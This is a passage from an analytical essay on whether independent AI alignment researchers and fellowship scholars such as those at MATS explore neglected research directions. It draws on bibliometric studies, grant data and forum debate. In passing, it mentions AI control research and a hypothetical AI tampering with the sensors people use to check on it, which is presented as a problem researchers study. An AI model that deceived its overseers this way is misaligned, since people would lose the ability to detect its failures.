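In the 2017 version, disruption fell steadily as teams grew from one member to 50, by 70% for papers, 30% for patents and 50% for software. A lone author was about as likely as a team of five to write a paper in the top 5% for citations, but 72% more likely to write one in the top 5% for disruption. Small teams also drew on older and less popular work.

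Wu and colleagues checked whether the effect arises because small teams work on different kinds of problem. They compared papers by the same author in teams of different sizes and adjusted for subject matter, and nearly two-thirds of the effect remained.

The main objection to the index is that a longer reference list lowers the score even if the research is no different, and large teams tend to cite more references. In the earlier example, suppose the paper's bibliography had included one more well-known reference. Five of the 12 papers that cited the work but none of its original references also cite this one, and so do 10 papers outside the original count. The index is now (7 − 13) / 50, or −0.12, so the extra reference has changed the paper's classification from disruptive to conventional. Comparing each author's papers with one another doesn't solve this if the author cites more when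 working in a larger team.

*The disruption index suffers from citation inflation* (2024) adjusts for reference lists and for the growth of citations over time. With these adjustments, disruption rises slightly with team size, but the difference between teams of two and teams of 25 is only 0.09 standard deviations, which the paper treats as noise. It also criticizes the original study for using percentiles. Most papers score very close to zero, so a tiny difference in the index can change a paper's percentile a lot.

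Wu's side replied in *Team Size and Its Negative Impact on the Disruption Index* (2025) that their critics had counted only the citations a paper received in its first five years. They reproduced the critics' result, but the disadvantage of large teams returned as they lengthened the period. Leibel and Bornmann (2025), in *Introducing multiverse analysis to bibliometrics*, tried to settle the matter by running many defensible versions of the analysis. They found a consistent disadvantage for large teams, but it was so small that they questioned whether it matters in practice.

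In the latest re-analysis, *Large scientific teams are more, not less, disruptive*, Huang and Xie (2026) used 47 million papers and first reproduced the original pattern, in which disruption falls as team size grows. They then randomly deleted references from larger teams' papers until the reference lists were as short as those of single-author papers. After this adjustment, disruption rose with team size. The result held whether they counted two years of citations or 30, so the dispute over the five-year period can't explain it.

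Huang and Xie also proposed a new index, which compares a paper with each of its references separately and averages the scores. Papers by single authors averaged 0.19 on this index, and papers by teams of ten or more averaged 0.25. They tested the index on papers that had won Nobel Prizes or other recognition. A randomly chosen recognised paper scored higher than a randomly chosen ordinary one at least 94% of the time. With the old index, this happened 26% to 79% of the time, depending on the prize.

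This test is less decisive than it looks, because a paper's score on the new index also rises with its citation count. Suppose a reference has 200 citations, and one in ten of the papers citing a newer work also cite that reference. If the newer work has 1,000 citations, it scores 0.73 against the reference. If it has 10, it scores 0.04, although the same share of the papers citing it don't cite the reference. Prizewinning papers usually have many citations, and larger teams' papers receive somewhat more citations, so part of the new result may reflect attention rather than disruption. Huang and Xie do not claim that adding people to a team causes disruption, and they studied only papers, not patents or software.

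The claim that small teams disrupt more is therefore too uncertain to support any conclusion about alignment. The effect is close to zero in some analyses and reversed in others. Even if it were solid, team size wouldn't distinguish independents from lab employees, because a lab can put two people on a project and an independent can join a collaboration of 20. Wu and colleagues also found exceptions to their pattern in engineering and computing, where researchers publish mainly at conferences, but the database used in the study covered only journals. Alignment research is closer to those fields than to biology.

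A less noticed finding from Wu and colleagues is that small teams were no more disruptive than large ones among papers from 2008 to 2012 that acknowledged money from major government agencies. They suggested that this might be because reviewers are cautious, because applicants expect them to be, or because teams feel bound to the plan they proposed. The finding relies on the same doubtful index, but any of these explanations could apply to independents, who also have to persuade a funder.

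### Long, failure-tolerant funding

*Incentives and Creativity* (Azoulay, Graff Zivin and Manso, 2009 working paper; published in the *RAND Journal of Economics* in 2011) compares two ways of funding American life scientists. The Howard Hughes Medical Institute (HHMI) chooses people rather than projects. Each scientist's first appointment lasted about five years, the first review was lenient, and HHMI gave those it dropped two more years of funding. The National Institutes of Health (NIH) mostly funds defined projects through a grant called the R01, which lasts three to five years and is hard to renew without results.

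Azoulay and colleagues compared 73 scientists whom HHMI appointed between 1993 and 1995 with 393 scientists who had won prestigious prizes early in their careers and relied mainly on NIH grants. HHMI did not choose its scientists at random, so Azoulay and colleagues gave more weight to the prizewinners who most resembled the HHMI scientists. They then compared how much each group's output changed.

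The preferred estimate is that HHMI appointment raised a scientist's total publications by 39% and publications in the top 1% for citations by 97%. The gap did not appear until four or five years after appointment. HHMI scientists also changed direction more, and the keywords of their earlier and later papers overlapped about 10% less.

They also published 35% more papers that did worse than their own least successful earlier work, which Azoulay and colleagues interpret as a sign of riskier bets. But their total output rose by 39%, so the extra failures may only reflect the larger number of papers. This comparison is rough because the two percentages come from different statistical methods.

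Selection is the most serious difficulty. Nintil, a blog that reviewed the study, notes that the HHMI scientists already averaged more than twice as many top-1% papers as the comparison group before their appointment. HHMI also looks closely at candidates' plans and at qualities that don't show up in publication records. If its judges are good at spotting people who are about to do great work, those people might have done it without the appointment. Azoulay and colleagues accept that they cannot rule this out.

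Nintil also points to a simpler estimate in the study, which puts the increase in top papers at 43% rather than 97%, and describes the 97% method as more prone to bias from earlier trends. The study favors the 97% method for the opposite reason, that the simpler one doesn't account for the different path HHMI scientists were already on before their appointment. Nintil's criticism is stronger on the novelty of the research, because the keywords HHMI scientists used were only about 0.027 years, or ten days, newer than the comparison group's.

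Prestige can raise citations too. In *The HHMI Bump*, Grant reports that papers written shortly before an HHMI appointment received 12% more citations than expected, although the appointment could not have improved their content. A 12% increase can't account for a 97% increase by itself, but it could lift some papers into the top 1%. HHMI scientists also had more money, and Azoulay and colleagues acknowledge that these scientists did not publish more papers per dollar.

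The NIH's Pioneer Award, a similar scheme, gives selected scientists five years of flexible money. Its evaluators had a closer comparison group, the finalists who missed out. According to Nintil, outside experts rated the winners' work as more innovative, though the winners had looked somewhat stronger before the award. The 35 awards from 2004 to 2006 cost $87.5 million, and NIH calculated that the same money would have paid for 64 to 100 ordinary grants. Most such sets of grants earned more citations in total than the Pioneers did. About 80% of the unsuccessful applicants still did at least part of the research they had proposed, so much of it would have happened without the award.

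Together these studies make it plausible that secure, flexible money leads some excellent scientists to change direction. They are weaker evidence about independence, because the HHMI scientists and the comparison group all worked at universities or research institutes. The two groups differed in the terms of their funding, not in whether they had an employer. An independent researcher whose grant runs out in six months can choose their topic but has little of the security that HHMI offers, while someone with a permanent post at a company may have that security but little choice of topic. HHMI scientists were also established heads of laboratories, typically with 10 to 25 people under them, and their advantage took longer to appear than many alignment agendas have existed.

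### Measuring exploration in alignment

It is unclear whether anyone has systematically calculated crowding, distance or disruption for alignment papers. Arb Research's review and Garg's sorting of fellowship projects provide topic categories, a first step towards measuring crowding. An analyst would also need to know when each project began, where its authors worked at the time and what others had already made public. Garg's material lists what programmes offered, which may differ from what scholars chose.

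Crowding is probably the most practical of the three measures for a field this small, because someone could check the projects by hand and ask the researchers why they chose them. But with only a few projects per topic, misclassifying one can change the result a great deal, and the first people to enter any field will score low on crowding whatever their reasons for entering it.

The disruption index is the least suitable measure. Some alignment work appears as forum posts, which may link to earlier work in the text instead of in a reference list, and citation databases may miss these posts. If an analyst did score them, their short reference lists would tend to raise the scores. Posts by independents would then look more disruptive than lab papers with long bibliographies, even if the two were equally original.

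## Do grant-funded independent researchers explore?

Without crowding figures for independents, the evidence has to come from grant records, which show what funders paid for, and from researchers' own accounts of how they chose their work. The grant records contain the least information about whether an idea was new, which is what matters most here.

### What personal grants pay for

The Long-Term Future Fund makes charitable grants to individuals and organisations, with much of the money going to work on risks from AI. In the comments on *Long-Term Future Fund April 2023 grant recommendations*, a reader asked how the grants divided among causes, and the fund replied that it had no good breakdown yet. A finer breakdown into training, work on established agendas and new ideas doesn't seem to exist for any year.

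An analyst who sorted the fund's grants by their one-line descriptions would often be guessing. For example, one grant, which the grant-data site Longterm Wiki checked in April 2026, gave Josh Clymer and collaborators summer stipends and a research budget for "technical safety standards projects". That description doesn't show whether they were starting something new, extending someone else's work or learning as they went.

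Manifund, which lets individuals called regrantors each decide how to give away a budget, has more recent figures. Fourteen of the larger grants on its lists, dated April 2025 to May 2026, range from $5,000 to $100,000, with a median of $27,500. Most went to organisations, programmes or shared projects, and one went towards a feature film. Only one has a title that suggests a single technical research project, a $41,000 grant for evaluating how AI models select attacks and how capable they are at hacking, and it may also have gone to a group. The lists show each regrantor's top grants, so they may leave out small stipends to individuals.

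Small grants are also hard to win. Astral Codex Ten's *ACX Grants Results 2025* (2025) reports that the blog's grant programme funded 42 of 654 applications, or about one in 16, though the applications covered every kind of cause. Government grants are larger. AISI's *Funding 60 projects to advance AI alignment research* announced the first grantees of the Alignment Project, which has £27 million in total. The 60 grants therefore average at most £450,000, and probably less, but that could still be many times a personal stipend. Many of the grantees may have employers.

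Six-month grants seem to be common, at least for people who have just finished a programme like MATS, which pairs new researchers with mentors. The best evidence on grant length is a comment on John Wentworth's *The Field of AI Alignment* (2024), an essay about why researchers avoid the hardest problems. The commenter, speaking for MATS, wanted some of its scholars to have one or two years to explore without six-month grants looming over them.

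### Pressures on independents

An independent researcher has no manager to assign topics and no product to protect from awkward findings. Failed projects also cost little. Tsvi, another commenter on *The Field of AI Alignment*, suggested that someone given $30,000 a year could start thinking about alignment from scratch, and compared each such person to a lottery ticket. This is an argument for exploration even if almost all of them fail.

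But a six-month grant soon comes up for renewal, and the researcher then has to show progress. One junior researcher wrote in the same discussion that almost everyone at that stage has an incentive to "paper grind", producing paper after paper, for longer than they should. This researcher had stopped over the previous six months and felt much happier, and would have stopped sooner without short grants that demanded visible progress. Another blamed paper grinding for their burnout. These are only two people's accounts, but both describe the pressure from experience, and both people had noticed the habit and wanted to stop.

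The wish to be hired has the same effect. The first of those two researchers still thought one good paper was worth writing, because it shows that its author can do safety research and makes the next application easier. *There should be more AI safety orgs* argues that existing organisations can't grow fast enough to absorb the available talent. Its author had just founded such an organisation and admits to bias. If the argument is right, some independents are job-seekers and will probably choose work that an employer will recognise.

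Many newcomers also lack anyone to work with. A physics PhD student asked Wentworth's readers how to find out whether they had anything to contribute. The student had no concrete research ideas but expected to develop some after working on the problem with somebody for a while, and was willing to be "an underpaid gopher" for someone with grand theoretical ambitions. Freedom from a manager did not help this student find a new idea.

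Funders' tastes also matter. Dan Hendrycks, director of the Center for AI Safety, has called the surge of interest in mechanistic interpretability "misguided", as Transformer reports, and has attributed it to the views of Anthropic's leadership and associated grantmakers. Personal contacts matter too. Alex Altair, an independent researcher who was choosing people for his new team, Dovetail, said it was much easier to take someone he already knew than to vet a stranger from the internet. If funders feel the same way, a stranger with an unfamiliar idea has to win their trust as well as persuade them of the idea.

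Reliance on public models and tools is another constraint. *What independent AI safety researchers actually need* (2026) claims that there is a "two-tier" system, in which academic labs and major safety organisations can study the insides of models while independents are limited to what is public. The post is weak evidence, because it doesn't measure anyone's access, it promotes one particular resource, and it says it was drafted with AI assistance for "an automated research communication project". It also doesn't account for open-weight models, which anyone with enough computing power can inspect because their developers publish the numbers that make up the network.

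Still, the complaint is plausible for the most capable closed models. David Krueger, an AI professor at the University of Montreal, told Transformer that some researchers feel their work is less relevant without access to models. Limited access might reduce exploration by pushing independents towards the same few open models and popular software, and so towards one another's projects. It might instead increase exploration by pushing them into mathematical theory, which requires no model.

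### Wentworth's argument

Wentworth thinks most alignment researchers work on problems where they can make progress rather than those most likely to decide whether humanity survives. He compares them to a drunk man who has lost his keys in a park and searches under a streetlight because that is where he can see. He takes this pattern as given and tries to explain it, so his essay offers a theory of how the field could drift towards tractable problems but little evidence that it has.

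The theory is mainly about selection. Wentworth imagines two newcomers, each with a short grant or a place on a programme. Alice works on eliciting latent knowledge, the problem of getting an AI system to report what it knows even when people can't check the answer. After a few months she correctly concludes that she is getting nowhere, and she moves into governance. Bob works on debate, in which AI systems argue against each other so that a person can judge the answer. He produces some small results, feels encouraged and keeps his funding. He stays in the field, although Wentworth thinks he has done nothing to solve the central problem.

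As a made-up example of how strong this effect could be, suppose 50 newcomers start on hard problems and 50 on easy ones. Funders renew a grant only if the researcher has something to show for it, which each time is true of 10% of the people on hard problems and 60% of those on easy ones. After two renewals, an average of 18 people are still working on the easy problems and fewer than one on the hard ones, although nobody has changed their mind about which problems matter. Wentworth acknowledges that the same thing would happen if the easy problems were the right ones to work on.

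Wentworth adds a psychological explanation. Carol, who also studies latent knowledge, realises that an AI system could tamper with the sensors people use to check on it, so that they would never learn of a failure. She sees no way to begin on this problem, and within seconds she turns back to something easier. She comes up with reasons afterwards, and may say that a simpler version will help a little or that future AI systems will handle the rest. Wentworth thinks that anyone who argues her out of one such reason will soon hear another.

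This part of the theory is hard to test because Wentworth can treat any reason for choosing an easier problem as a rationalisation. One commenter doubted that people flinch like this, since pointing out a new difficulty tends to earn them respect. Another replied that people do flinch, and that five years earlier they had admitted it more openly, saying that the real problems were too hard and that they needed to eat and have friends.

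Weisberg and Muldoon's agents learn the true height of a patch as soon as they reach it, so they can't make Bob's mistake. On Wentworth's account, researchers see only how much output a patch yields, and Bob is making steady progress by that measure, which is the wrong one.

Alice and Bob both start from someone else's published proposal, though, so neither is a maverick. They differ in how hard their problems are, not in how new their approaches are. Someone could invent a new way of working on an easy problem, and Wentworth would still call it streetlighting. His argument therefore counts against independents as explorers only to the extent that the hard problems are also untried.

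He would recruit people with roughly the technical skill of a physics postdoc, who in his experience can often see how to start on problems that stump others. He would also have them form a community mostly separate from the existing field, so that its enthusiasms didn't draw them back to easier problems.

### The replies

Leo Gao agreed in the comments on *The Field of AI Alignment* that most everyday alignment work is streetlighting, but thought Wentworth was wrong to conclude that the whole field had gone astray, because most work in any field is poor and a few people do good work anyway. He compared alignment with research on making AI more capable, where older specialists in language and vision insisted for years that neural networks were only matching surface patterns, and the papers that later proved most important attracted little attention at first.

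Wentworth accepted the last point but complained that in alignment the poor work is also the most popular. He proposed judging research by whether it would still be useful once the rest of the problem had been solved in ways nobody can yet predict. By that standard he made an exception for interpretability, which he said might plausibly be on course to handle the core problems if the field had about ten times as much time as it seems to have.

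Gao's example counts against the hope that mavericks will rescue the field. According to Gao, researchers looked down on making models larger because it wasn't novel. A maverick, who avoids whatever others have already tried, would also have passed over scaling. Progress came from pushing a known method much further than most people thought worthwhile, a strategy that Weisberg and Muldoon left out of their model.

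Another critic questioned whether anyone knows which problems are the hard ones. Theorists' lists differ. Paul Christiano, founder of the Alignment Research Center, wrote down 27 disagreements with the list by Eliezer Yudkowsky, whose writing started much of the field. So most people's picture of the problem must be wrong, and a determined researcher may spend years on something irrelevant. The critic guessed that this kind of stubbornness had done as much harm as streetlighting. A reviewer who later marked the essay down said that much of what Wentworth calls streetlighting is a sensible preference for problems people can solve.

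Others thought Wentworth had the field's history backwards. One commenter called theoretical work on the foundations of agency "a castle in the clouds" and said alignment became a serious subject only when researchers began experimenting on real models. Abstract work rarely faces a real-world test that could show it is wrong. Another commenter cited a 2017 post in which the AI researcher Yann LeCun noted that the telescope came before optics and the steam engine before thermodynamics. A defender of theory answered that nobody can yet test what a superintelligent system would do, so experimenters will also have to rely on analogies and general arguments to predict it.

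Wentworth also got at least one fact wrong. He blamed the field's direction on recruitment through university clubs full of ordinary undergraduates. The commenter from MATS replied that undergraduates had made up only about 20% of its scholars over the last four or so programmes, and that student groups came last in a list of six main sources of applicants.

Most of these objections are about whether tractable work is bad, so they don't refute the claim that short grants select for it. A funder could check that claim against its own records. If it is true, researchers on their third grant should be working on easier problems than researchers on their first, partly because those with harder problems have left. If there is no such difference, short grants are probably not filtering researchers in the way Wentworth describes.

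A commenter who had met 100 to 200 people in AI safety over two years said that the vast majority were doing "tractable/legible/comfortable things", and that very few got as far as trying anything on the hard problems. That fits Wentworth's theory, but it is one person's impression and doesn't separate independents from everyone else. The commenter also thought that even an ideal field would have a similar imbalance.

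### Working alone

Researchers without an employer can still keep track of what others have tried, as mavericks must, and some who worked largely on their own kept in close touch with other people. A commenter called aysja cited Darwin and Einstein as scientists willing to stay confused for years without publishable results on their main question. Someone else added that Einstein had worked largely alone and might have gone faster with collaborators. A third person then pointed out that Darwin sent at least 7,591 letters and Einstein more than 14,500, though not all of them were about science.

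Advice to new independents is mixed on this point. *How To Get Into Independent Research On Alignment/Agency* tells them to forget any clever idea they arrived with and start from a blank slate, but also to read a lot of other people's work, including vague and half-technical material, until they understand how others see the problem. Someone who does both could become a maverick. The physics student got more extreme advice, which was to keep the existing field from influencing them too much, work the problem out from scratch with tools they already knew, and look at alignment researchers as an anthropologist might look at aliens. In Weisberg and Muldoon's terms, this comes close to telling them to be a control agent.

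Control agents did better than mavericks on the corrected 2009 landscape, so the advice isn't obviously bad. But agents in that model lose almost nothing by revisiting a patch, while an independent researcher who unknowingly repeats finished work may waste a whole grant.

In the model, every visit leaves a mark, even a visit to worthless ground, but people in alignment who get nowhere often don't write about it. Several of Wentworth's readers wanted more reports of failure, and one recalled how much effort cognitive neuroscience had wasted on studies that others had already tried and never reported. An independent who searches the literature, finds nothing and starts work is following the maverick's rule, but may still be repeating an approach that has already failed several times.

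Newcomers can also duplicate each other's work because they read the same things. *So you want to contribute to AI governance research*, which is about policy rather than technical work, warns that many of them pick questions from the same outdated lists. Several people may then separately start on a question that someone else has already answered. Fellowships avoid some of this by marking which projects already have a team, but independent researchers have no such record to check.

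Public accounts of failure can mislead too. One commenter noted that the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, an early centre of theoretical alignment work, essentially declared defeat, and that many people then concluded that all such approaches were doomed. If they were wrong, this is the danger Alexander and colleagues described, in which a mistaken report of low value keeps mavericks away from worthwhile research. In that case, a researcher who carried on regardless would have been more useful to the field than one who was put off.

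The internet makes isolation less likely. Many independents can post unfinished ideas on LessWrong, a forum popular with alignment researchers, and get criticism within days. One regular user said these exchanges raised objections they could have found alone, but more slowly. The Alignment Forum is more selective, and Transformer reports that authors must earn "significant trust" from its members before they can post. These forums give outsiders an audience without an employer, but that audience is another group to please.

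### Which independents fit the label

There is little evidence that independent researchers in general are mavericks. The evidence is mostly about what they are free to do, and in the few first-hand accounts of short grants, people used that freedom cautiously. People who quit independent work are also less likely to comment on forum posts, so these accounts may miss those who felt the most pressure.

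Early-career researchers who are on grants of about six months and hoping for a job have the most reason to follow. Many are still learning the field, and working on a known agenda is a reasonable way to do that.

The maverick label fits best for experienced people who have savings or funding that will last more than a year, know what others have tried, and chose their question because it was neglected. Wentworth, an independent researcher, is probably one. He studies natural abstractions, the idea that very different minds will tend to settle on the same basic concepts for describing the world. His commenters disagreed about this work, but that doesn't make him less of a maverick. One, usually critical of such theory, wanted funders to support it as an exception. Another thought the mathematics might hold up but gave an extremely low probability to advanced AI systems using these concepts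 widely enough for his plan to work.

Nobody knows how many independent researchers belong to this last group. To find out, a funder could ask each grantee what they had read before choosing a topic, who else they thought was working on it, and what they would have done with two years of funding instead of six months.

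## Do fellowship scholars explore?

Programmes and mentors have usually narrowed the choice of topic before a fellowship scholar starts work, because the programme chooses the mentors and the mentors decide what they will supervise. A scholar may therefore follow a mentor closely while the programme explores, if it gives places to mentors whose approaches few others are pursuing.

### How a fellowship project comes about

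The first step is choosing mentors. For its winter 2024–25 programme, MATS received applications from 87 would-be mentors, who wanted 223 scholars in total, and it had room for about 80. Twelve advisors from non-profits, company safety teams, policy think-tanks and grantmaking organisations scored the applicants from 1 to 10. At least three advisors read each application, except one that came in late. MATS generally accepted those who averaged 7 or higher. It then picked some of those between 5 and 7 to make the research more varied, partly because it suspected that its advisors had biases.

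MATS selects its advisors, the advisors select mentors, the mentors select scholars, and the scholars often select their own projects. MATS calls this a "chain of trust".

Each MATS mentor or group of mentors describes a "stream", a research agenda with places for scholars. About 2,200 people applied for summer 2026, according to MATS's *Stream–applicant matching*, an unsigned analysis that appears to use the programme's internal data. Of these, 1,059 got as far as applying to particular streams, whose mentors ranked them. MATS made about 120 offers and 108 people accepted. Forty of them joined their first-choice stream and 26 their second or third choice. Another 24 joined a stream lower on their list, so at least 50 scholars worked on an agenda they had not put first. The other 18 joined a stream they hadn't listed, often because they had submitted no list.

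How much say scholars have over their projects depends on the stream. According to the programme page for MATS's *Summer 2026* cohort, the mentors of a stream on cybersecurity benchmarks will assign the project but let scholars decide how to carry it out. In a stream on AI control, which develops safeguards meant to hold even if an AI system tries to get around them, the mentor proposes several projects but will also consider a scholar's own idea. In a stream on the theory of agency, the mentor and scholar aim to agree on a topic by the second week.

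Many mentors in experimental research share one large "megastream". Anthropic opens it with a session in which dozens of researchers from Anthropic, OpenAI, Redwood Research and elsewhere pitch projects. Scholars can pitch too, and they have about a week to try projects out before ranking them. Whoever pitched a project becomes its main mentor and has the final say on important decisions. A week may be enough to find out that a project won't work, but it is a short time to learn what everyone else has tried, which a maverick would have to do.

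The main programme lasts 10 to 12 weeks. Scholars traditionally submit a research plan halfway through and present their work at a symposium at the end. In winter 2023–24, mentors also assessed 56 of the scholars. MATS reports that they thought 77% could write a first-author paper for a top conference, 41% could get a job offer from an AI company's safety team, and 16% could found a research organisation. These ratings measure ability and employability, so a scholar could do well on all of them without trying anything new.

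Scholars can then apply for a funded extension of 6 to 12 months, and in recent cohorts MATS has accepted about 80% of those who applied. The extra time could matter a lot for exploration. Discussing the winter 2023–24 programme, a MATS staff member described scholars in the ten-week main phase as "incredibly time crunched". The longest extension gives a scholar well over a year in total, more than twice the length of a six-month grant. But scholars usually have a topic and a mentor when the extension starts, and it is meant to continue that work.

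### Three programmes compared

The Anthropic Fellows Program follows much the same steps, but all the mentors work for one company. PIBBSS brings researchers from other disciplines into AI safety. The organisation that runs it is now called Principles of Intelligence (PrincInt), but the fellowship has kept the old name.

| Programme | Length | Stipend | Computing budget |
|---|---|---|---|
| MATS, summer 2026 | 12 weeks | $15,000 in total | $12,000 in total |
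| MATS, autumn 2026 | 10 weeks | $5,000 a month | $8,000 a month |
| MATS, winter 2027 | 12 weeks | $6,400 a month | Up to $16,000 a month for technical work |
| Anthropic, May and July 2026 | 4 months | $3,850 a week | About $15,000 a month |
| PrincInt, summer 2026 | 3 months | $4,000 a month | None advertised |
| PIBBSS, winter 2026–27 | About 3 months | $3,000 a month | None advertised |

MATS and PIBBSS also provide housing or help pay for it. MATS is much larger. It had 77 scholars in winter 2024–25 and planned for 120 scholars and 100 mentors in summer 2026. It has also moved from two cohorts a year to three. The winter PIBBSS cohort has about 20 places. Anthropic began with a six-month pilot for 10 to 15 people, and more than 200 have taken part since early 2025.

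Anthropic's fellows choose among ideas that its researchers pitch, and the work has to fit the company's research priorities. Those priorities are fairly broad, ranging from interpretability and security to model welfare, the study of whether AI systems have interests that matter morally. But fellows have no obvious way to pursue a project that nobody at Anthropic thinks is worthwhile. They also have limited inside access, because they mostly use open-source models and the same public interfaces as outside developers. Their main advantages over an independent researcher are money, computing power and regular meetings with the company's staff.

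PIBBSS looks for people with doctoral-level research experience in subjects such as neuroscience, evolutionary biology, political theory and linguistics. They don't need a project in mind when they apply, because they develop a proposal and find a mentor over several rounds of interviews. An ecologist who applies a method from ecology to an old alignment question may be the first to try that approach, even with an alignment researcher as mentor.

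MATS's selection for experimental research, by contrast, favors applicants who already have relevant experience. In summer 2026 it scored applicants 50% on research skills, 35% on technical skills and 15% on soft skills. Before combining these, it multiplied the research score by 1 if the applicant's experience was directly relevant to their chosen streams, by 0.85 if it was adjacent, and by 0.6 if it was distant. If two applicants would each get 8 out of 10 for everything, the one with directly relevant experience keeps a score of 8, and the one from a distant field drops to 6.4. This is a sensible way to find people who can finish a project in 12 weeks, but it makes entry harder for the people most likely to bring unfamiliar methods.

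In a funding request, PIBBSS said that its separate affiliate programme widened the range of research bets in the field, while its fellowship widened the range of people. A varied group of people may well produce varied research, but PIBBSS counts the fellowship mainly as a way of training talent.

### Does the programme explore when its scholars follow?

In winter 2023–24, MATS mentors most often "shaped" a scholar's project, though some assigned a topic or offered a list. A scholar who takes on the next experiment in a mentor's agenda resembles the extractors in Thoma's model, who work right beside a known result without repeating it. Most scholars are therefore followers in a loose sense, although one who pitches their own project can be an exception.

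MATS does try to explore at the level of the programme. It says it wants a "diverse portfolio of research bets", so that some may pay off even if others fail. One way to test this is to compare the people who applied to be mentors with the people MATS accepted. For winter 2024–25, it published the figures by research track:

| Track | Applied to mentor | Accepted mentors | Scholars |
|---|---|---|---|
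| Oversight and control | 18 | 11 | 24 |
| Evaluations | 14 | 8 | 17 |
| Interpretability | 24 | 7 | 18 |
| Governance and strategy | 15 | 6 | 8 |
| Agency | 15 | 6 | 10 |

The agency track includes theories of how ideal agents behave and cooperate. Interpretability had the most applicants but one of the lowest acceptance rates, at 29%, compared with 61% for oversight and control. After interpretability took up 44% of scholars' research in winter 2023–24, MATS said it wanted the subject to dominate less. A year later, 23% of scholars worked on it.

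MATS moved places away from the most crowded topic, as a maverick would, but most of them didn't go to neglected topics. The programme may have been leaving one popular area for another that was becoming popular. Oversight and control rose from 17% to 31% over the same year, and Ryan Kidd, who helps to run MATS, had called AI control a "vital and growing" part of his strategy. He thought the approach had more support among leading researchers than its critics realised.

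The scoring of mentor applicants could also work against unusual ideas. Suppose four advisors give one applicant scores of 10, 9, 3 and 2, and all give another a 7. The second is accepted under the rule of thumb. The first averages 6 and depends on MATS's discretion, although two advisors thought the work outstanding. To guard against this, MATS uses the band between 5 and 7 to add variety, and in neglected areas it gives more attention to the advisors who specialise in them. But only one of the 12 advisors worked on agent foundations, the mathematical theory of agency, so in that subject the second safeguard rests largely on one person's opinion. This didn't obviously hurt the agency track as a whole, where MATS accepted 40% of applicants, compared with about 44% overall.

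Outsiders have found the process hard to check. One reader of MATS's account said the statistics on advisors' fields and types of employer were not very informative, and asked for names. MATS had withheld the names so that advisors could be frank, but later released ten of the 12. The ten included Neel Nanda of Google DeepMind, who has supervised about 60 MATS scholars. MATS ignored any ratings advisors gave themselves.

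MATS broke down the accepted mentors by track and research style but not by employer. For summer 2026 it listed Anthropic, Google DeepMind, OpenAI, the UK's AI Security Institute and non-profits such as Redwood Research and METR among the mentors' employers. Without numbers for each employer, readers can't tell how much of the programme's research the companies direct. Knowing every mentor's name wouldn't be enough either, because one mentor may take ten scholars and another only one.

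The two-level answer is therefore only partly right. MATS spreads its scholars over several agendas and has deliberately cut back the most crowded one. It also brings in new mentors: 16 of the 23 in winter 2023–24 had not mentored for it before. But a new mentor can work on an old topic, and established researchers must first judge the mentor's work promising. The programme mainly divides people among agendas that already have supporters. Alexander and colleagues' distinction applies here, since a group can work on many different projects without anyone in it looking for untried ones. PIBBSS has a better claim to explore, because it seeks out people from fields distant from AI safety, but it has far fewer places.

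### Where alumni go

*MATS Alumni Impact Analysis* (utilistrutil, 2024) is the most useful published survey of where fellows go, though it is a few years old. It covers 72 people from MATS's first four programmes, 46% of all participants. About 49% were working or interning on alignment, and 29% were doing alignment research independently. So fellowships produce independent researchers as well as staff for organisations, and the two groups overlap more than is commonly assumed.

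Those figures add up to 78% of respondents still in alignment research, but more than half of the alumni didn't reply. The true share could be anywhere from about 36%, if none of those people were still in the field, to about 90%, if all of them were. In a later correction, MATS listed three alumni who had said they were working on AI capabilities. Two of them were at Anthropic, working on pretraining, the main training run of a new model.

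Newer figures are less detailed. In its advertising for summer 2026, MATS said 80% of alumni who graduated before 2025 worked directly in AI safety or security and 10% had co-founded active startups in the field. It now puts the first figure at 75% for everyone who graduated before 2026. MATS gives no response rate for either claim and doesn't say how many alumni work in companies, in non-profits or independently. PIBBSS says its more than 73 alumni have gone into government, AI companies, universities and independent research, but not how many went to each.

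Anthropic says that over 35% of its past fellows joined the company full-time to work on safety, and that over 65% have published work from the fellowship. According to an advert for the 2026 cohorts, over 80% of earlier fellows had produced papers. The two publication figures may be based on different cohorts or different definitions of success.

These programmes all report on themselves, and good results help them attract money and applicants. The main outside check is *Where do AI safety fellows go?*, whose author looked up 647 current and former fellows of nine programmes on LinkedIn, including 218 from MATS and 31 from PIBBSS. About 80% of alumni were still in AI safety, most of them at non-profits. The author treats this result as a rough indication. The sample covers only an estimated third to a half of all alumni, and classifying them relied partly on AI tools and personal judgement.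 Several of the nine programmes also specialise in governance, where there are fewer company jobs, so the non-profit result may not hold for technical researchers.

About 11% of the people in that sample went on to another fellowship. One commenter wondered how many did so mainly for the money and would have been better off with a grant. If many did, some scholars may be choosing new mentors and topics to stay funded when they would rather continue their existing work.

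MATS surveyed its alumni again in 2025 and got 123 replies, mostly from people who had stayed in touch. When MATS asked what the programme had done for them, 32 mentioned research or technical skills, 30 a stronger CV, 24 professional connections and 21 a reference from their mentor. So for many scholars, part of a project's value is how it looks to the next employer or funder, which gives them a reason to pick something those people will recognise.

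### Do fellowships feed the labs?

After its winter 2023–24 programme, MATS warned that supporting too many mentors with the same style of research might accidentally steer the whole field, since it had about 60 scholars and the field had roughly 500 technical researchers. Its summer 2026 cohort was twice as large, and other programmes also let mentors set the direction. Pivotal, a London fellowship, used to select fellows first and then find them mentors. In 2025, according to Pivotal's *Applications Open*, it began asking people to apply to particular mentors with specific research directions.

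When MATS asked its winter 2023–24 scholars which organisations interested them for a career fair, Anthropic, DeepMind and OpenAI were the most popular. MATS explained that most of these scholars were working on agendas with world-leading teams at the labs. Akash, a reader who works in AI policy, replied that cause and effect probably ran both ways, and that MATS had chosen both the mentors and the scholars. He thought most scholars could do more good at government institutes, at non-profits or by starting something new, and asked whether the best use of a training programme was really "serving as an upskilling program for the scaling labs".

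Nanda, who acknowledged a bias as a DeepMind employee, defended the scholars' preferences. He argued that whoever builds the most powerful AI ought to have an excellent alignment team, and that some research needs direct access to frontier models. He also thought that beginners learn engineering faster at a lab, and that inexperienced people who start organisations usually fail. These are good reasons for an individual to take a lab job, but the field as a whole could still end up with too many people on the labs' agendas, even if each of them made a sensible choice.

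Kidd pointed out that the career fair survey had asked which organisations should attend, so it showed little about how many scholars would rather start their own projects. He also said that MATS had tried to broaden its research but couldn't find the mentors. It had approached seven governance researchers in 2023 and only one was interested. That was a fair reply at the time, but it was less convincing by winter 2024–25, when 15 people had applied to mentor in governance and strategy and MATS accepted six. A shortage of volunteers could no longer explain the small number of places, although MATS might still have had too few strong applicants.

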